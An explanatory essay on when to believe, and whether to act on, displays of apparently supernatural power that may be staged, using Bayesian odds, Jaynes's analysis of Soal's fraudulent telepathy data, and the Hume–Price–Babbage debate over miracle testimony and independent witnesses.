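# Acting on evidence for an all-powerful being when the evidence may be staged

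## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An event that seems to require supernatural power may be the work of a real supernatural being, a trickster may have staged it, or the witness may have misread it. A being with real powers may also be lying about who it is and what it wants. How much to believe each explanation is a question for epistemology, the study of what people have good reason to believe, while how to act is a question for decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. Philosophers have argued for centuries about belief in miracles, and the question of how to act has come up again in two modern thought experiments: Newcomb's problem, in which a being predicts people's choices, and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an enormous return.

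### The case and four explanations of it

The discussion uses a single case. A stranger stops a woman on an empty street and tells her that he is all-powerful. To prove it, he points at a parked car. The car rises three metres off the road with nothing touching it, hangs there for a minute and comes back down. He then asks her for $100 and promises her a million dollars in the morning.

She has to judge how probable it is that the stranger is what he claims to be, and decide whether to give him the $100. The probability alone does not settle whether she should pay. Paying could be the better choice even if she were nearly certain that he is a fraud, provided the payment were small enough and the prize large enough. She could also do better to keep her money even if she were certain that he lifted the car by his own power, because a being that can lift cars may not intend to pay its debts.

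The genuine hypothesis is that the being exists, has the powers it claims and is truthful about its offer. An all-powerful being that meant to keep the $100 without honoring the offer would not qualify.

The deception hypothesis is that the evidence arose without any such powers. "Deception" here is broader than in ordinary speech. It covers a hidden crane and a crew of accomplices, but also a drug in the woman's coffee, a hallucination, or an honest mistake about what she saw, even though no one else has deceived her in that last case.

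A powerful deceiver is a being that has real extraordinary powers but lies about their extent, its identity or its offer. One example is a being that can lift cars but has no other extraordinary power, and claims to be almighty. Another is an almighty being that makes an offer it never intends to keep.

Finally, the man may be ordinary, with no powers, no trick and no error on her part. This possibility makes a floating car very unlikely, but it belongs on the list because she had every reason to expect it a minute earlier, and whatever probability it loses once the car is in the air has to go to the other possibilities.

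### Credence and Bayes's rule

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If several explanations cover every possibility and no two can both be true, a person's credences in them must add up to 1. A prior is a person's credence before they take a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is their credence afterwards.

Suppose that, before the stranger opens his mouth, the woman gives the genuine hypothesis a credence of 10⁻¹² (one in a million million) and deception a credence of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). That leaves

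1 − 0.000001 − 0.000000000001 = 0.999998999999

for nothing unusual, which is almost 1. The powerful deceiver stays out of the arithmetic for now.

These priors are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a reasonable person could defend very different ones. The prior for deception implies that someone who met one new stranger every day would expect to encounter a faked or imagined display of this kind about once in 2,700 years. The prior for a genuine display is a million times lower. Neither prior is zero, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior to get the posterior, so no evidence could ever raise a prior of zero.

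For a hypothesis A and evidence E, the rule is

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E),

where P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which a person can seldom work out. But if she writes the rule once for A and once for a rival hypothesis B, and divides one line by the other, P(E) cancels:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

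In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds of A against B equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is.

Mark Xu, in a short essay on strong evidence, applies the rule to something as plain as an introduction. He once told someone his name, and he guesses that the person would then have happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". Odds of 20:1 correspond to a credence of 20/21, or about 95 per cent. Before he spoke, the odds that a given person had that name were, on a generous estimate, one to a million. For the prior to become the posterior, the likelihood ratio must have been twenty million to one:

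(1 : 1,000,000) × (20,000,000 : 1) = 20 : 1.

Those two words provided roughly 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Xu concludes that extraordinary evidence may be more common than people think. If he is right, a tiny prior does not by itself rule out belief, and someone who wanted to defend the stranger with the car could start with that argument.

Readers of Xu's essay were uneasy about the calculation. One commenter would believe a man who introduced himself as Mark Xu but would doubt one who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. To explain the difference, the commenter quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who distinguishes claims that are merely unlikely from claims that are "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody who deals out a jumbled pack suspects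 that something is wrong. A pack in perfect order, suit by suit from the two to the ace, is just as improbable under fair shuffling, but it looks fishy because the order would be quite likely if nobody had shuffled the pack. Someone who had put the chance of an unshuffled pack at 1 in 1,000, and who expected such a pack to be in order, would conclude after seeing the perfect order that the odds were about 10⁶⁵ to 1 that nobody had shuffled it.

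Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, raised the same worry about the licence example. Suppose that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery. The thief is then just as likely as the real Mark Xu to have a licence that reads "Mark Xu". The likelihood ratio is 1, so odds of 999:1 in favour of the real man stay at 999:1, and examining licences cannot raise anyone's confidence that he is the real man above 99.9 per cent.

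The same evidence can be overwhelming for choosing between one pair of hypotheses and worthless for choosing between another. Hearing "Mark Xu" all but rules out that the speaker is an honest man called John, but it does very little to rule out an impostor. The woman on the street is in a similar position. The floating car is strong evidence that something unusual is happening, whatever lifted it. But her prior odds for the genuine hypothesis against deception are 1 to 1,000,000. To make those odds even, the display would have to be a million times more probable coming from a real almighty being than from fraud, error or delusion.

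### Expected utility

To choose, she needs to know how good or bad each possible outcome would be, as well as how probable it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The standard rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

Let p be her credence that the million dollars will arrive if she pays, and suppose for simplicity that every dollar is worth the same to her. Paying then has an expected value of

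p × $1,000,000 − $100,

against zero for walking away. The two are equal when p is 1 in 10,000. At a credence of 1 in 1,000 she would be 99.9 per cent sure of losing her money, and the sum would still favour paying by $900. If instead she takes the genuine hypothesis to be her only chance of the million and keeps her prior of 10⁻¹², the promise is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent and she should keep walking.

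The assumption about dollars favors the stranger, since for most people the millionth dollar matters far less than the hundredth. A worse problem, and the one Pascal's mugging relies on, is that he chooses the size of the prize and can name a bigger one without giving anything up.

### Omega and the con man

*Is Omega Impossible?*, a post on the rationality and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong, puts the question about as directly as anyone has. Omega is the usual name in these debates for a being that predicts people's choices almost without error and is honest by the rules of the puzzle. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes Omega as a superintelligence from another galaxy that sets out two boxes, fills one according to its prediction of what a person will take, and has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

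One of the poster's two complaints is that the assumption of an infallible predictor may hide a logical contradiction. Even an omnipotent god could not make a square circle, and a person can derive anything from a premise such as 2 + 2 = 5. Commenters answered this fairly quickly by pointing out that Newcomb's problem needs only a reasonably reliable predictor.

The complaint about evidence held up better. Millions of people have watched magicians make a signed card turn up in a sealed envelope or in a spectator's pocket, and they recognise that they have seen a trick. The poster cannot see why Omega deserves more trust. In the discussion underneath, the poster calls 100 correct predictions out of 100 pathetic evidence against a con man, given that the illusionists Siegfried and Roy could fool thousands of people a day with tigers in cages. Nor would a patchier record be more convincing,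 because a clever fraud might miss now and then on purpose, to look like something with real limits. (The poster would go along with the supposed fraud anyway, for the money, but that is a view about what to do and leaves the disbelief untouched.)

One commenter answered the title's question by writing a small program that played Omega and was never wrong. The program set the box's contents after the player chose, but displayed a message that they had been set beforehand. The poster thanked the commenter for making the point.

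The complaint came from a worry about artificial agents. The poster wrote that "if you can believe in Omega at face value, you can believe in god", and that an AI that mistook a con man for a god would not be friendly (the forum's term for designed to be safe and beneficial to people). The poster estimated that people who fake being Omega are almost infinitely more common than true Omegas. Whoever builds such a system therefore has to decide how much evidence it should require before concluding that it has met a real one.

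The main reply in the thread is that this objection mistakes the purpose of Omega problems, which are idealised tests of formal decision theories, not preparation for meeting Omega. They bring out the theories' strengths and weaknesses, especially where agents have to model themselves and each other. Another commenter noted that doubt about the evidence is ruled out within the puzzle, because one of its premises is that the player is sure of Omega's honesty and reliability. A forum member called TimS had already argued more generally, in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (2012), that a person who disputes the premises of a thought experiment is changing the subject, and should notice that and justify it. A further reply conceded that every supposed Omega in practice might be a con man, but held that an algorithm on which the future of the universe might depend should still not break down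 on the rare exception.

This seems right as a defence of Newcomb's problem, since a test of decision theories may stipulate whatever it needs. The poster was partly complaining that a test designed for one purpose didn't serve another. But the reply doesn't help the woman on the street, because nobody has stipulated anything about the stranger. She is trying to find out how powerful and honest he is, and her evidence is a show he put on himself, so the change of subject is justified in her case.

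In that situation, the poster advises putting a number on the chance of a trick one has not yet figured out, and expecting that number to be large. The poster illustrates this with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, retold from memory. A NASA engineer told Feynman that the probability of a rocket motor exploding on take-off was zero. Feynman persuaded him that an engineer could not give that answer, so he changed it to "epsilon", the mathematician's symbol for a quantity as small as one likes. Feynman then asked what the value of epsilon was and how the engineer had arrived at it.

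## How a display of power can make trickery the most probable explanation

Nobody can say exactly how probable an undiscovered trick is, but leaving it out of a calculation means giving it a probability of zero, which was the engineer's mistake in the Feynman story. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) calculated how much difference this omission can make. He took a published experiment in which a woman seemed to read minds and asked what a reader who had not witnessed it should believe.

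### Mrs Stewart's 37,100 guesses

Samuel Soal, who taught mathematics at London University, and his former student Frederick Bateman published the experiment in a book in 1954. In each trial one person concentrated on one of five cards and Gloria Stewart tried to name it. Pure guessing would be right a fifth of the time, so 37,100 trials should give

37,100 × 0.2 = 7,420

correct answers, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure from the average) of √(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410, a success rate of 25.36 per cent. That is only about one extra hit in every 19 guesses, but over so many trials it puts Mrs Stewart 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

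Any exact total is improbable, just as any exact order of a shuffled pack is, so Jaynes also works out how probable this one would be if she really were telepathic. He supposes that she names each card correctly with probability 0.2536. Exactly 9,410 hits then has a probability of about 1 in 210, which is nothing remarkable. Writing n for the number of trials, f for her success rate and p for the rate expected by chance, the likelihood ratio of chance to telepathy is

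exp(−n × [f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))]) ≈ e⁻³¹⁴,

or about 1 in 10¹³⁶. Someone who considers only these two hypotheses has to believe in telepathy almost regardless of where they started. A person who began with a credence of one in a million million would finish with odds of 10¹²⁴ to 1 in its favour.

The calculation is a little rough. Jaynes chose the success rate that fitted best after seeing the data, and someone who had thought every rate from 20 to 100 per cent equally likely would have to divide the ratio by about 140. He also admits to neglecting correlations: after a few hundred trials above chance, a sensible observer expects the same excess to continue. And he warns that the common normal approximation would have overstated the evidence in Mrs Stewart's favour by more than eight orders of magnitude. With a factor of 10¹³⁶ against it, chance would remain implausible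 after any of these corrections.

### Adding the ways to be deceived

Jaynes still doesn't believe that Mrs Stewart is telepathic. He can vouch only that a report of the experiment exists, and something other than telepathy could have produced it. The records may contain mistakes. Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror for fun without the experimenters noticing. The experimenters may have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including honest mistakes. He guesses that a person could think of perhaps 100 such hypotheses before they became far-fetched.

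Suppose that each of the hundred deception hypotheses has a prior of one in a million, for a combined prior of 1 in 10,000, and use Jaynes's prior of 10⁻¹⁰ for telepathy. Suppose also, as he does, that deception would be about as likely as telepathy to produce the reported score. The data then rule out chance but don't favor either remaining explanation over the other. Deception therefore remains a million times more probable than telepathy, which ends up with a probability of about one in a million.

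The same reasoning works for any extraordinary claim. Let g be the prior of the genuine hypothesis and d the prior of deception, and let r be how many times more probable the evidence is under deception than if the claim is true. Then

P(genuine | evidence) ≤ g / (g + r × d).

This is an upper limit because any probability left for chance reduces the total available to the other two explanations. If deception could produce the evidence as easily as an all-powerful being could, r is 1 and the limit is g / (g + d), the prior of the genuine hypothesis divided by the sum of the two priors. A more astonishing feat raises the limit only if it is harder to fake, which makes r smaller.

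Mrs Stewart would have reached this limit early. Given her rate of success and a prior for deception of 1 in 10,000, deception becomes as probable as chance after about 1,100 guesses. A reader who had forgotten about deception would find telepathy more probable than chance after about 2,700. The other 34,000 or so guesses would make that reader more certain of telepathy, but they would not change the odds between telepathy and deception.

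Jaynes imagines the anger and dismay of a telepathy researcher whose overwhelming evidence fails to persuade anyone. The two sides could be using the same arithmetic with different priors. Someone who gives telepathy a prior of 1 in 100 and deception 1 in 1,000 will be 91 per cent sure of telepathy after reading the same report. Jaynes describes this as a division between educated people, who distrust marvels, and uneducated people, who are hungry for them. That is unkind, and Soal's admirers included educated people. The statistician Chris Scott (1988) recounts in *From the archive* that the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who had a reputation for extreme caution, published a 15-page paper in 1944 presenting Soal's earlier experiments as proof of telepathic precognition. Broad differed from Jaynes in how probable he thought it was that someone like Soal would cheat or blunder.

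### The floating car

To update her priors, the woman on the street needs to know how probable the floating car is under each explanation except the powerful deceiver, which is still left out.

If the stranger is almighty, the probability that she sees a car hang in the air for a minute is set at 1, which is generous because he could have chosen many other wonders. If the display is faked or imagined, the probability is 1 in 100, because most such displays would take an easier form. If he is an ordinary man and there is no trick or mistake on her part, the car could rise only through an unheard-of freak of nature, so the probability is 10⁻¹⁵. These figures, like the priors, are illustrative.

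| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the floating car | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10⁻¹² | about 0.0001 |
| Deception | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | about 0.9999 |
| Nothing unusual | almost 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.0000001 |

The posteriors come from dividing each product by the sum of all three, which is about 1.0001 × 10⁻⁸.

A minute earlier she was almost certain that nothing odd was going on. Now she should be 99.99 per cent sure that she is the victim of a trick or a mistake. The feat with the car is a hundred times more probable if the stranger is genuine than if he is a fraud, so it lowers the odds in favour of deception from 1,000,000 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. For the two explanations to be equally probable, the feat would have to be a million times more probable if he is genuine.

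The answer depends heavily on the 1 in 100. If she had supposed that an almighty being, too, would pick this wonder only one time in 100, r would be 1 and the probability of the genuine hypothesis would stay at one in a million. If she thought that only one fake in 100 million could look like this, the same rule would make the genuine hypothesis about 100 times more probable than deception. Much of the dispute over a display like this is therefore about what fraud and error can do, and most spectators know very little about that. Someone who has no idea how a magician could lift a car has little basis for saying that only one fake in 100 million could manage it.

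Even so, the display has brought her credence that the stranger is genuine to almost exactly 1 in 10,000, the level at which paying him breaks even. If every dollar is worth the same to her and only a genuine being would pay her, his promise is now worth about a cent less than the $100 he wants.

### When a display would lower belief in the claim

According to Jaynes, when believers report sensational data to convince people, the evidence has "the opposite effect". Laplace had noticed something similar nearly two centuries before, in his essay on probability. Taken literally, this is wrong in the woman's case, because the evidence raised her credence that the stranger is almighty from 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻⁴, a factor of a hundred million. In Jaynes's example, with the priors used above, the probability of telepathy also rises, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶, because the probability that chance loses is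 divided between telepathy and deception.

Jaynes is right about trust. The woman's credence that nothing was misleading her fell from 99.9999 per cent before the car went up to about 0.01 per cent afterwards. A claimant who wants people to believe him has failed if they go from hardly considering fraud to being nearly certain of it, even if they also take his claim much more seriously than before.

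Evidence lowers credence in a claim only if it is less probable when the claim is true than when it is false. If the stranger on the street is not almighty, the probability that she sees a car float is only about 10⁻⁸. The first display therefore raises her credence that the stranger is almighty if an almighty being would be any more likely than that to produce it. A steel cable plainly attached to the car's roof would lower her credence, because an almighty being has so little use for one. Almost any display without such an obvious sign of trickery would raise it.

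Once she strongly suspects a trick, her credence that the stranger is almighty can fall much more easily. Suppose she asks to feel underneath the car while it is in the air, and he refuses. If nine frauds in ten would refuse and only one almighty being in ten would, the odds against his being almighty go from 10,000 to 1 to 90,000 to 1. Her credence is now about a ninth of what it was before he refused, but still some ten million times higher than before she met him. Someone watching a stage magician is almost certain of deception from the start. A feat that conjurers perform every night, and that a god would have no particular reason to choose, is then evidence that the performer is not a god.

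### What Soal had done

Jaynes didn't need to know how Soal and Bateman had obtained their figures for his argument to work, but other people spent decades finding out. Much of their work concerned Soal's experiments with his other star subject, Basil Shackleton, which Broad had praised.

In the 1950s C. E. M. Hansel proposed that the person looking at the cards had been swapping them, which would have required only one accomplice in each session. Soal replied, correctly according to Scott, that this could not explain all the results. But refuting one theory of how he cheated did little to clear him because, in Jaynes's terms, it eliminated only one of about 100 hypotheses.

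Further evidence came out slowly. When an American psychologist asked to see a score sheet in 1956, Soal said he had lost the records on a train. Gretl Albert, who had taken part in one of the Shackleton sessions, said she had seen him changing ones into fours and fives. Soal kept her accusation out of print by threatening a libel action, but in 1960 he had to publish it. In 1973, Scott and P. Haskell reported that the surviving records of three of the 40 sittings, including the one Albert had attended, contained statistical traces of such changes. The changes could explain the entire effect in those sittings. Scott, who was a party to the argument, says that almost all the parapsychologists who commented continued to defend Soal.

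Most of them gave in after Betty Markwick published her 1978 study of the numbers that had determined the target cards. She found that Soal had reused long runs of digits from earlier sessions. Many of the repeated runs contained an extra digit that was not in the original, and these extra digits nearly always matched Shackleton's guesses. The natural explanation is that Soal left gaps and filled them in once he knew the guesses.

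Mrs Stewart's own records took longer to discredit. The Psi Encyclopedia entry *Samuel George Soal* summarises a 2018 study by Markwick and Donald West, which concluded that most of the score sheets in the archive were doctored copies that Soal had made years afterwards. Some of the witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and Bateman, shown one of the copies, said his signature on it was forged. On the few originals, Markwick found odd ink or alignment in some of the digits that had produced hits. She thinks Soal probably swapped Mrs Stewart's guess sheets for false ones during the sessions, with guesses chosen to fit places where he had left the target digits faint or easy to alter. The encyclopedia concludes that none of the Stewart experiments can be trusted. Its publisher is hardly hostile to Soal, since it is the Society for Psychical Research, which once had him as its president.

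A false result of this kind can arise without cheating. The statistician Persi Diaconis (1978) described how Soal and Bateman found their effect in a much-discussed card-guessing experiment. Their first analysis showed nothing beyond chance, but several years later they noticed that the subject's guesses seemed to match the card two places further down the pack. Trying several ways of scoring could produce a modest excess by chance, even in honest data. It could not produce Mrs Stewart's score, because even a million ways of scoring would account for only six of the 136 orders of magnitude.

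The exposure shows that Jaynes was right to rank deception above telepathy in this case. Given what a reader could know from the published report, his disbelief would have been just as reasonable if Soal had been honest. Jaynes accepts the uncomfortable consequence that listeners who reason perfectly well can disbelieve people who are telling the truth.

### True reports that met with disbelief

This had happened with meteorites. Jaynes writes that in Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. Anyone who knew some mechanics found the idea preposterous, and country people's mistakes and tall tales were always an easier explanation. As long as a scholar thought such mistakes were more common than falling stones, a new story from a village could do little to change which explanation seemed more probable.

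Early in the afternoon of 26 April 1803, stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, about 3,000 of them according to the introduction to an English translation of Biot's *The Meteorite Report*. France's interior minister sent Jean-Baptiste Biot, a young physicist, to investigate. According to *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he first examined the local minerals and man-made objects, and only then took statements from travellers, coachmen, clergymen and other citizens. The fallen stones differed from the local ones in composition and structure, as the American Astronomical Society (2018) notes. Had they matched the local rock or the waste from a local furnace, a mistake would have been an easy explanation. Biot also mapped where the stones had landed, and Espace pour la vie (2023), a Montreal museum group, calls his map the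 first of its kind. The stones' composition and the pattern of their fall would have been hard for a villager to fake.

Jaynes credits L'Aigle with changing the minds of educated people, including Laplace, but it was probably not the only cause. The physicist Ernst Chladni had already argued in the 1790s that stones fall from space, and chemists had analysed stones from earlier falls by 1802. But Chladni had not visited the site of a fall and questioned the witnesses, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Didn't Believe in Meteorites Until 1803* identifies as a weakness. The claim was already somewhat less improbable by the time Biot set out, and his inquiry made the rival explanations much harder to maintain.

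Jaynes met this kind of disbelief himself. G. L. Bretthorst's 1987 doctoral thesis applied Bayesian methods to estimating the frequencies of changing signals, such as the decaying signals in nuclear magnetic resonance. He and Jaynes found that these methods improved resolution by orders of magnitude over the usual technique, the Fourier transform. Jaynes thinks that other researchers would have believed a claimed improvement of 50 per cent at once and eagerly adopted the method. But when the two reported the improvement they had actually found, their colleagues thought it more likely that they were "irresponsible charlatans" than that any new method could be so good.

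The method's inventors overcame doubts about it by publishing many numerical analyses and giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on any data they liked. A made-up example shows why this would help. Suppose a sceptical researcher assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the method being this good, and 1 in 20 to its inventors being frauds or having fooled themselves. If the inventors would make the same announcement in either case, hearing it leaves the odds at 50 to 1 against the method. The researcher then runs the program on data she chose herself. Suppose a method that works will pass this test, while a worthless one would pass only once in 1,000 times. One successful test then changes the odds to 20 to 1 in the method's favour.

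This is Jaynes's own account, and he was defending work he had a share in. Still, the doubters had the program on their own machines, and Biot could pick up the stones and compare them with the rocks around them. But the stranger chose the car, the street and the moment, and the woman had only her memory of the event once the car was back on the road.

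## Whether more tests and more witnesses can rule out deception

The woman on the street could ask the stranger to do it again, or knock on doors to find other people who had watched the car go up. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much such evidence can establish, mostly in relation to the resurrection of Jesus. A handful of witnesses or tests can make even a very improbable claim likely if each has a separate chance of exposing a fraud. But more of them may add no evidence beyond the first if a single trick could fool them all.

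### Hume's maxim

In "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume considered when to believe people who report a miracle. His general maxim was that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle" unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". A witness has a claim on Hume's belief if and only if the testimony meets that condition.

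Let M be the miracle and T the testimony. The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), translates the maxim as

P(M | T) > P(not M | T).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the maxim requires the miracle to be more probable than not, given the testimony. Earman complains that this is a tautology. Hume's contemporary George Campbell had already granted that the maxim was certainly true, but called it the least significant truth ever "ushered into the world with such solemnity".

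Bayes's rule gives it a more useful form:

P(M) × P(T | M) > P(not M) × P(T | not M).

The right-hand side of Hume's inequality has to include every lie, trick and mistake that could have produced the testimony, and it is easy to leave some out. The woman can treat her own eyes as the witness. For the floating car, the left-hand side was 10⁻¹² and the right-hand side was about 10⁻⁸, so the display fell short of Hume's standard by a factor of 10,000.

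Earman accepts asking for strong evidence, but he objects to a much bolder claim in the early editions of Hume's chapter, that testimony for a miracle could never amount even to a probability. In the 1768 edition, Hume wrote only that it never had. Earman wonders whether Richard Price persuaded Hume to make the change, but finds the evidence unclear.

### Price's lottery and Laplace's urn

Price was a minister who edited Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication after Bayes died. He pointed out that people believe very improbable things on slight testimony all the time. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, its readers reasonably believe it, though the odds against that number were millions to one. Price concluded that improbability by itself does not weaken testimony. In his view, if a witness has no motive to deceive and is right nine times out of ten, whatever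 she reports is 90 per cent probable, however improbable it was beforehand.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in 1814 when this is correct. Suppose a box holds 1,000 numbered tickets, someone draws one, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces number 79. If her mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong numbers, the two ways of getting this announcement have the probabilities

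79 won and she reports it: 1/1,000 × 0.9 = 0.0009

another number won and she says 79: 999/1,000 × 0.1/999 = 0.0001.

The odds are nine to one that ticket 79 won, as Price said. They would be the same with a million tickets, because a larger lottery makes it less likely both that 79 wins and that a mistaken witness happens to say 79.

Laplace then replaced the tickets with one white ball and 999 black ones. The same witness announces that the ball is white. Every mistake about a black ball now produces this report, so the second probability is 999/1,000 × 0.1, or 0.0999, and the chance that the ball really was white is only 1 in 112. With a million balls it would be about 1 in 111,000. Hume's maxim therefore has some content when only one false report is possible, because the witness must then be more reliable the rarer the event is. For her report to make a white ball among 1,000 more likely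 than not, she would have to mistake black for white less than about once in 1,100 times.

A motive can make the lottery case work like the urn case. If the witness has a bet on 79 and names it whenever she misreports, the chance that 79 won also drops to 1 in 112. Price had allowed for motives, but Earman points out that Price's conclusion still fails for the urn, where honest mistakes are enough to cause the same drop.

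Price's example shows that a prior of 10⁻¹² is not enough reason to ignore testimony, but the stranger's case is otherwise a poor match for the lottery. Someone who wants $100 from a passer-by has an obvious reason to claim to be almighty, so we shouldn't expect his lies to be spread evenly over a million other claims.

### Babbage's witnesses

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, accepted Hume's maxim and used it to argue against him. He wrote in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* that if witnesses are independent and tell the truth more often than not, a large enough number of them will always make it less probable that their shared testimony is false than that the miracle occurred.

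exapologist (2011), a blog on the philosophy of religion, quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne's summary of Babbage's example. A trillion people have died and none has come back to life. A rule of Laplace's for such unbroken runs then puts the chance that the next one will at about 1 in 10¹². In the chapter as The Victorian Web reproduces it, thirteen witnesses are enough if each states one falsehood for every hundred truths. Each of them multiplies the odds by 100, so six would already bring a prior of 1 in 10¹² to even odds. Thirteen is the number needed for a stricter standard, on which the falsehood of the reports must end up less probable than the resurrection was at the outset.

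Earman puts the argument in a general form. Let p be the probability that a witness reports the miracle if it happened, and q the probability that she reports it if it did not. After N independent witnesses,

posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)ᴺ.

This requires only that p be larger than q, so the witnesses can be quite unreliable. If each would report the miracle 90 per cent of the time when it happened (p) and 60 per cent of the time when it did not (q), 35 of them would still overcome odds of a million to one against it.

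Witnesses are independent in the sense used here if someone who already knows whether the miracle happened would learn nothing more from one witness about what the next will say. This must hold both if the miracle happened and if it did not.

Earman uses the result to show that testimony could in principle establish a miracle, but he doesn't use it to defend any actual miracle. He says he would not believe in alien abductions even if a worldwide poll found hundreds of millions of people who remembered one. People who report abductions draw similar pictures of their captors, which he takes as a sign that they have seen the same television programmes. Even witnesses kept away from television and from each other might give matching false reports, because human brains could be prone to the same false experience. Pieces of a flying saucer, however, would sway him.

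### Repeated tests of the stranger

Before the stranger lifted anything, the woman's odds were 1 to 1,000,000 for a genuine almighty being against deception. Imagine that she had ignored the car and set him tests of her own. A genuine being would pass every time, and each test would independently catch 99 frauds out of 100. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 100, and three passes make them even:

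(1 : 1,000,000) × 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 : 1.

After a fourth pass she should be 99 per cent sure that he is genuine.

This assumes that a fraud who has passed two tests is as likely as any other to fail the next. In practice, he is probably better prepared than most. Suppose a fraud who has passed the first test has a 50% chance of passing each later test. The first pass still brings the odds to 1 to 10,000, but each pass after that only doubles them. She would need about 14 further passes to reach even odds, instead of two.

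Suppose, in a worse case, that one fraud in 1,000 has a method that beats every test of the kind she is using, while each test independently catches 99 in 100 of the others. Her odds then approach 1 to 1,000 and go no further, however many more tests she runs, just as the identity thief with a perfect forgery limited what a driving licence could prove.

| Tests passed | Each test independent | Frauds who pass the first test pass half the later ones | One fraud in 1,000 passes every test |
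|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,990 |
| 3 | even | 1 to 2,500 | 1 to 1,001 |
| 15 | 10²⁴ to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

After 15 passes, the woman could be almost certain that the stranger is genuine, undecided, or 99.9 per cent sure that he is a fraud. She cannot work out which of these is right from the results, because he has passed 15 times in every column. She has to use what she knows about the tests to judge how they might fail together.

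### One stage and many witnesses

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) that witnesses can lack the independence Babbage needs even if they have never colluded. In his example, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) explains in detail, a self-proclaimed prophet has announced a miracle on a large stage at a set time. Sealed cells surround the stage, and each holds an honest, sensible sceptic who has never had any contact with the others. Each sceptic writes down what she sees and leaves the report in her cell. Every report describes a man of about 150 pounds walking across a tank of water with nothing to hold him up.

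None of the witnesses could have influenced another, but they all watched the same event. Suppose the man was an illusionist who later reads their reports. When he learns from the first report that his trick fooled a careful observer, he should become more confident that it fooled the next observer too. If the reports were independent, the first would not change his confidence about the next.

Someone who doesn't know what happened on the stage faces the same difficulty. Suppose she starts out thinking that an illusion good enough to fool everyone is 1,000 times more probable than a real walk on water. After reading 500 reports that the walk was real, she should still think the illusion is 1,000 times more probable, because both would produce the same reports. Unanimous reports do count against poorer illusions. If each viewer had a 1 in 100 chance of seeing through the illusion, it would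 have only about 1 chance in 150 of fooling all 500.

The witnesses' good character does little to rule out deception. Hume wanted witnesses of unquestioned good sense, learning and integrity. Babbage, in another chapter on The Victorian Web, used a witness's moral character to judge whether he was lying and his intellectual character to judge whether he was deceiving himself. The people in the cells would do well by all these standards. But a good illusion fools honest and intelligent people, and it fools them all for the same reason.

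This does not refute Babbage's theorem, since Earman had stated the independence conditions explicitly. Ahmed argues that testimony about a single event will hardly ever meet them. His conclusion depends on a person's initial beliefs. Someone who thought a real walk on water more probable than a perfect illusion could read the same 500 reports and still think so. Ahmed replies that even religious believers should begin as sceptics about any particular miracle, because they reject most of the miracles that other people report.

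Actual witnesses have seldom been kept apart from one another. Paul's statement that 500 people saw the risen Jesus is one report, as Philosophical Disquisitions notes, and the later gospel writers knew the earlier gospels. Peter Millican (2013), a Hume scholar, criticises Earman for saying so little about how anyone could establish that witnesses were independent. This seems to me the more damaging objection in practice, since a historian cannot separate the witnesses after the event.

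### When agreement lowers confidence

More agreement can even make a conclusion less probable. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016, *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*) calculates how this happens when a test has a small chance of going wrong for every observer at once.

In the simplest example, a Roman pot is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. But one pot in 100 comes from a manufacturer who added the element to the clay, and these pots test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. After five positive results out of five, the pot is about 95 per cent likely to be British. Further positive results lower that probability, because an ordinary British pot should test negative three times in ten, so a long unbroken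 run suggests that somebody added the element. After 20 positive results, the probability of a British origin is about 62 per cent, and it falls towards 50 per cent if the run continues.

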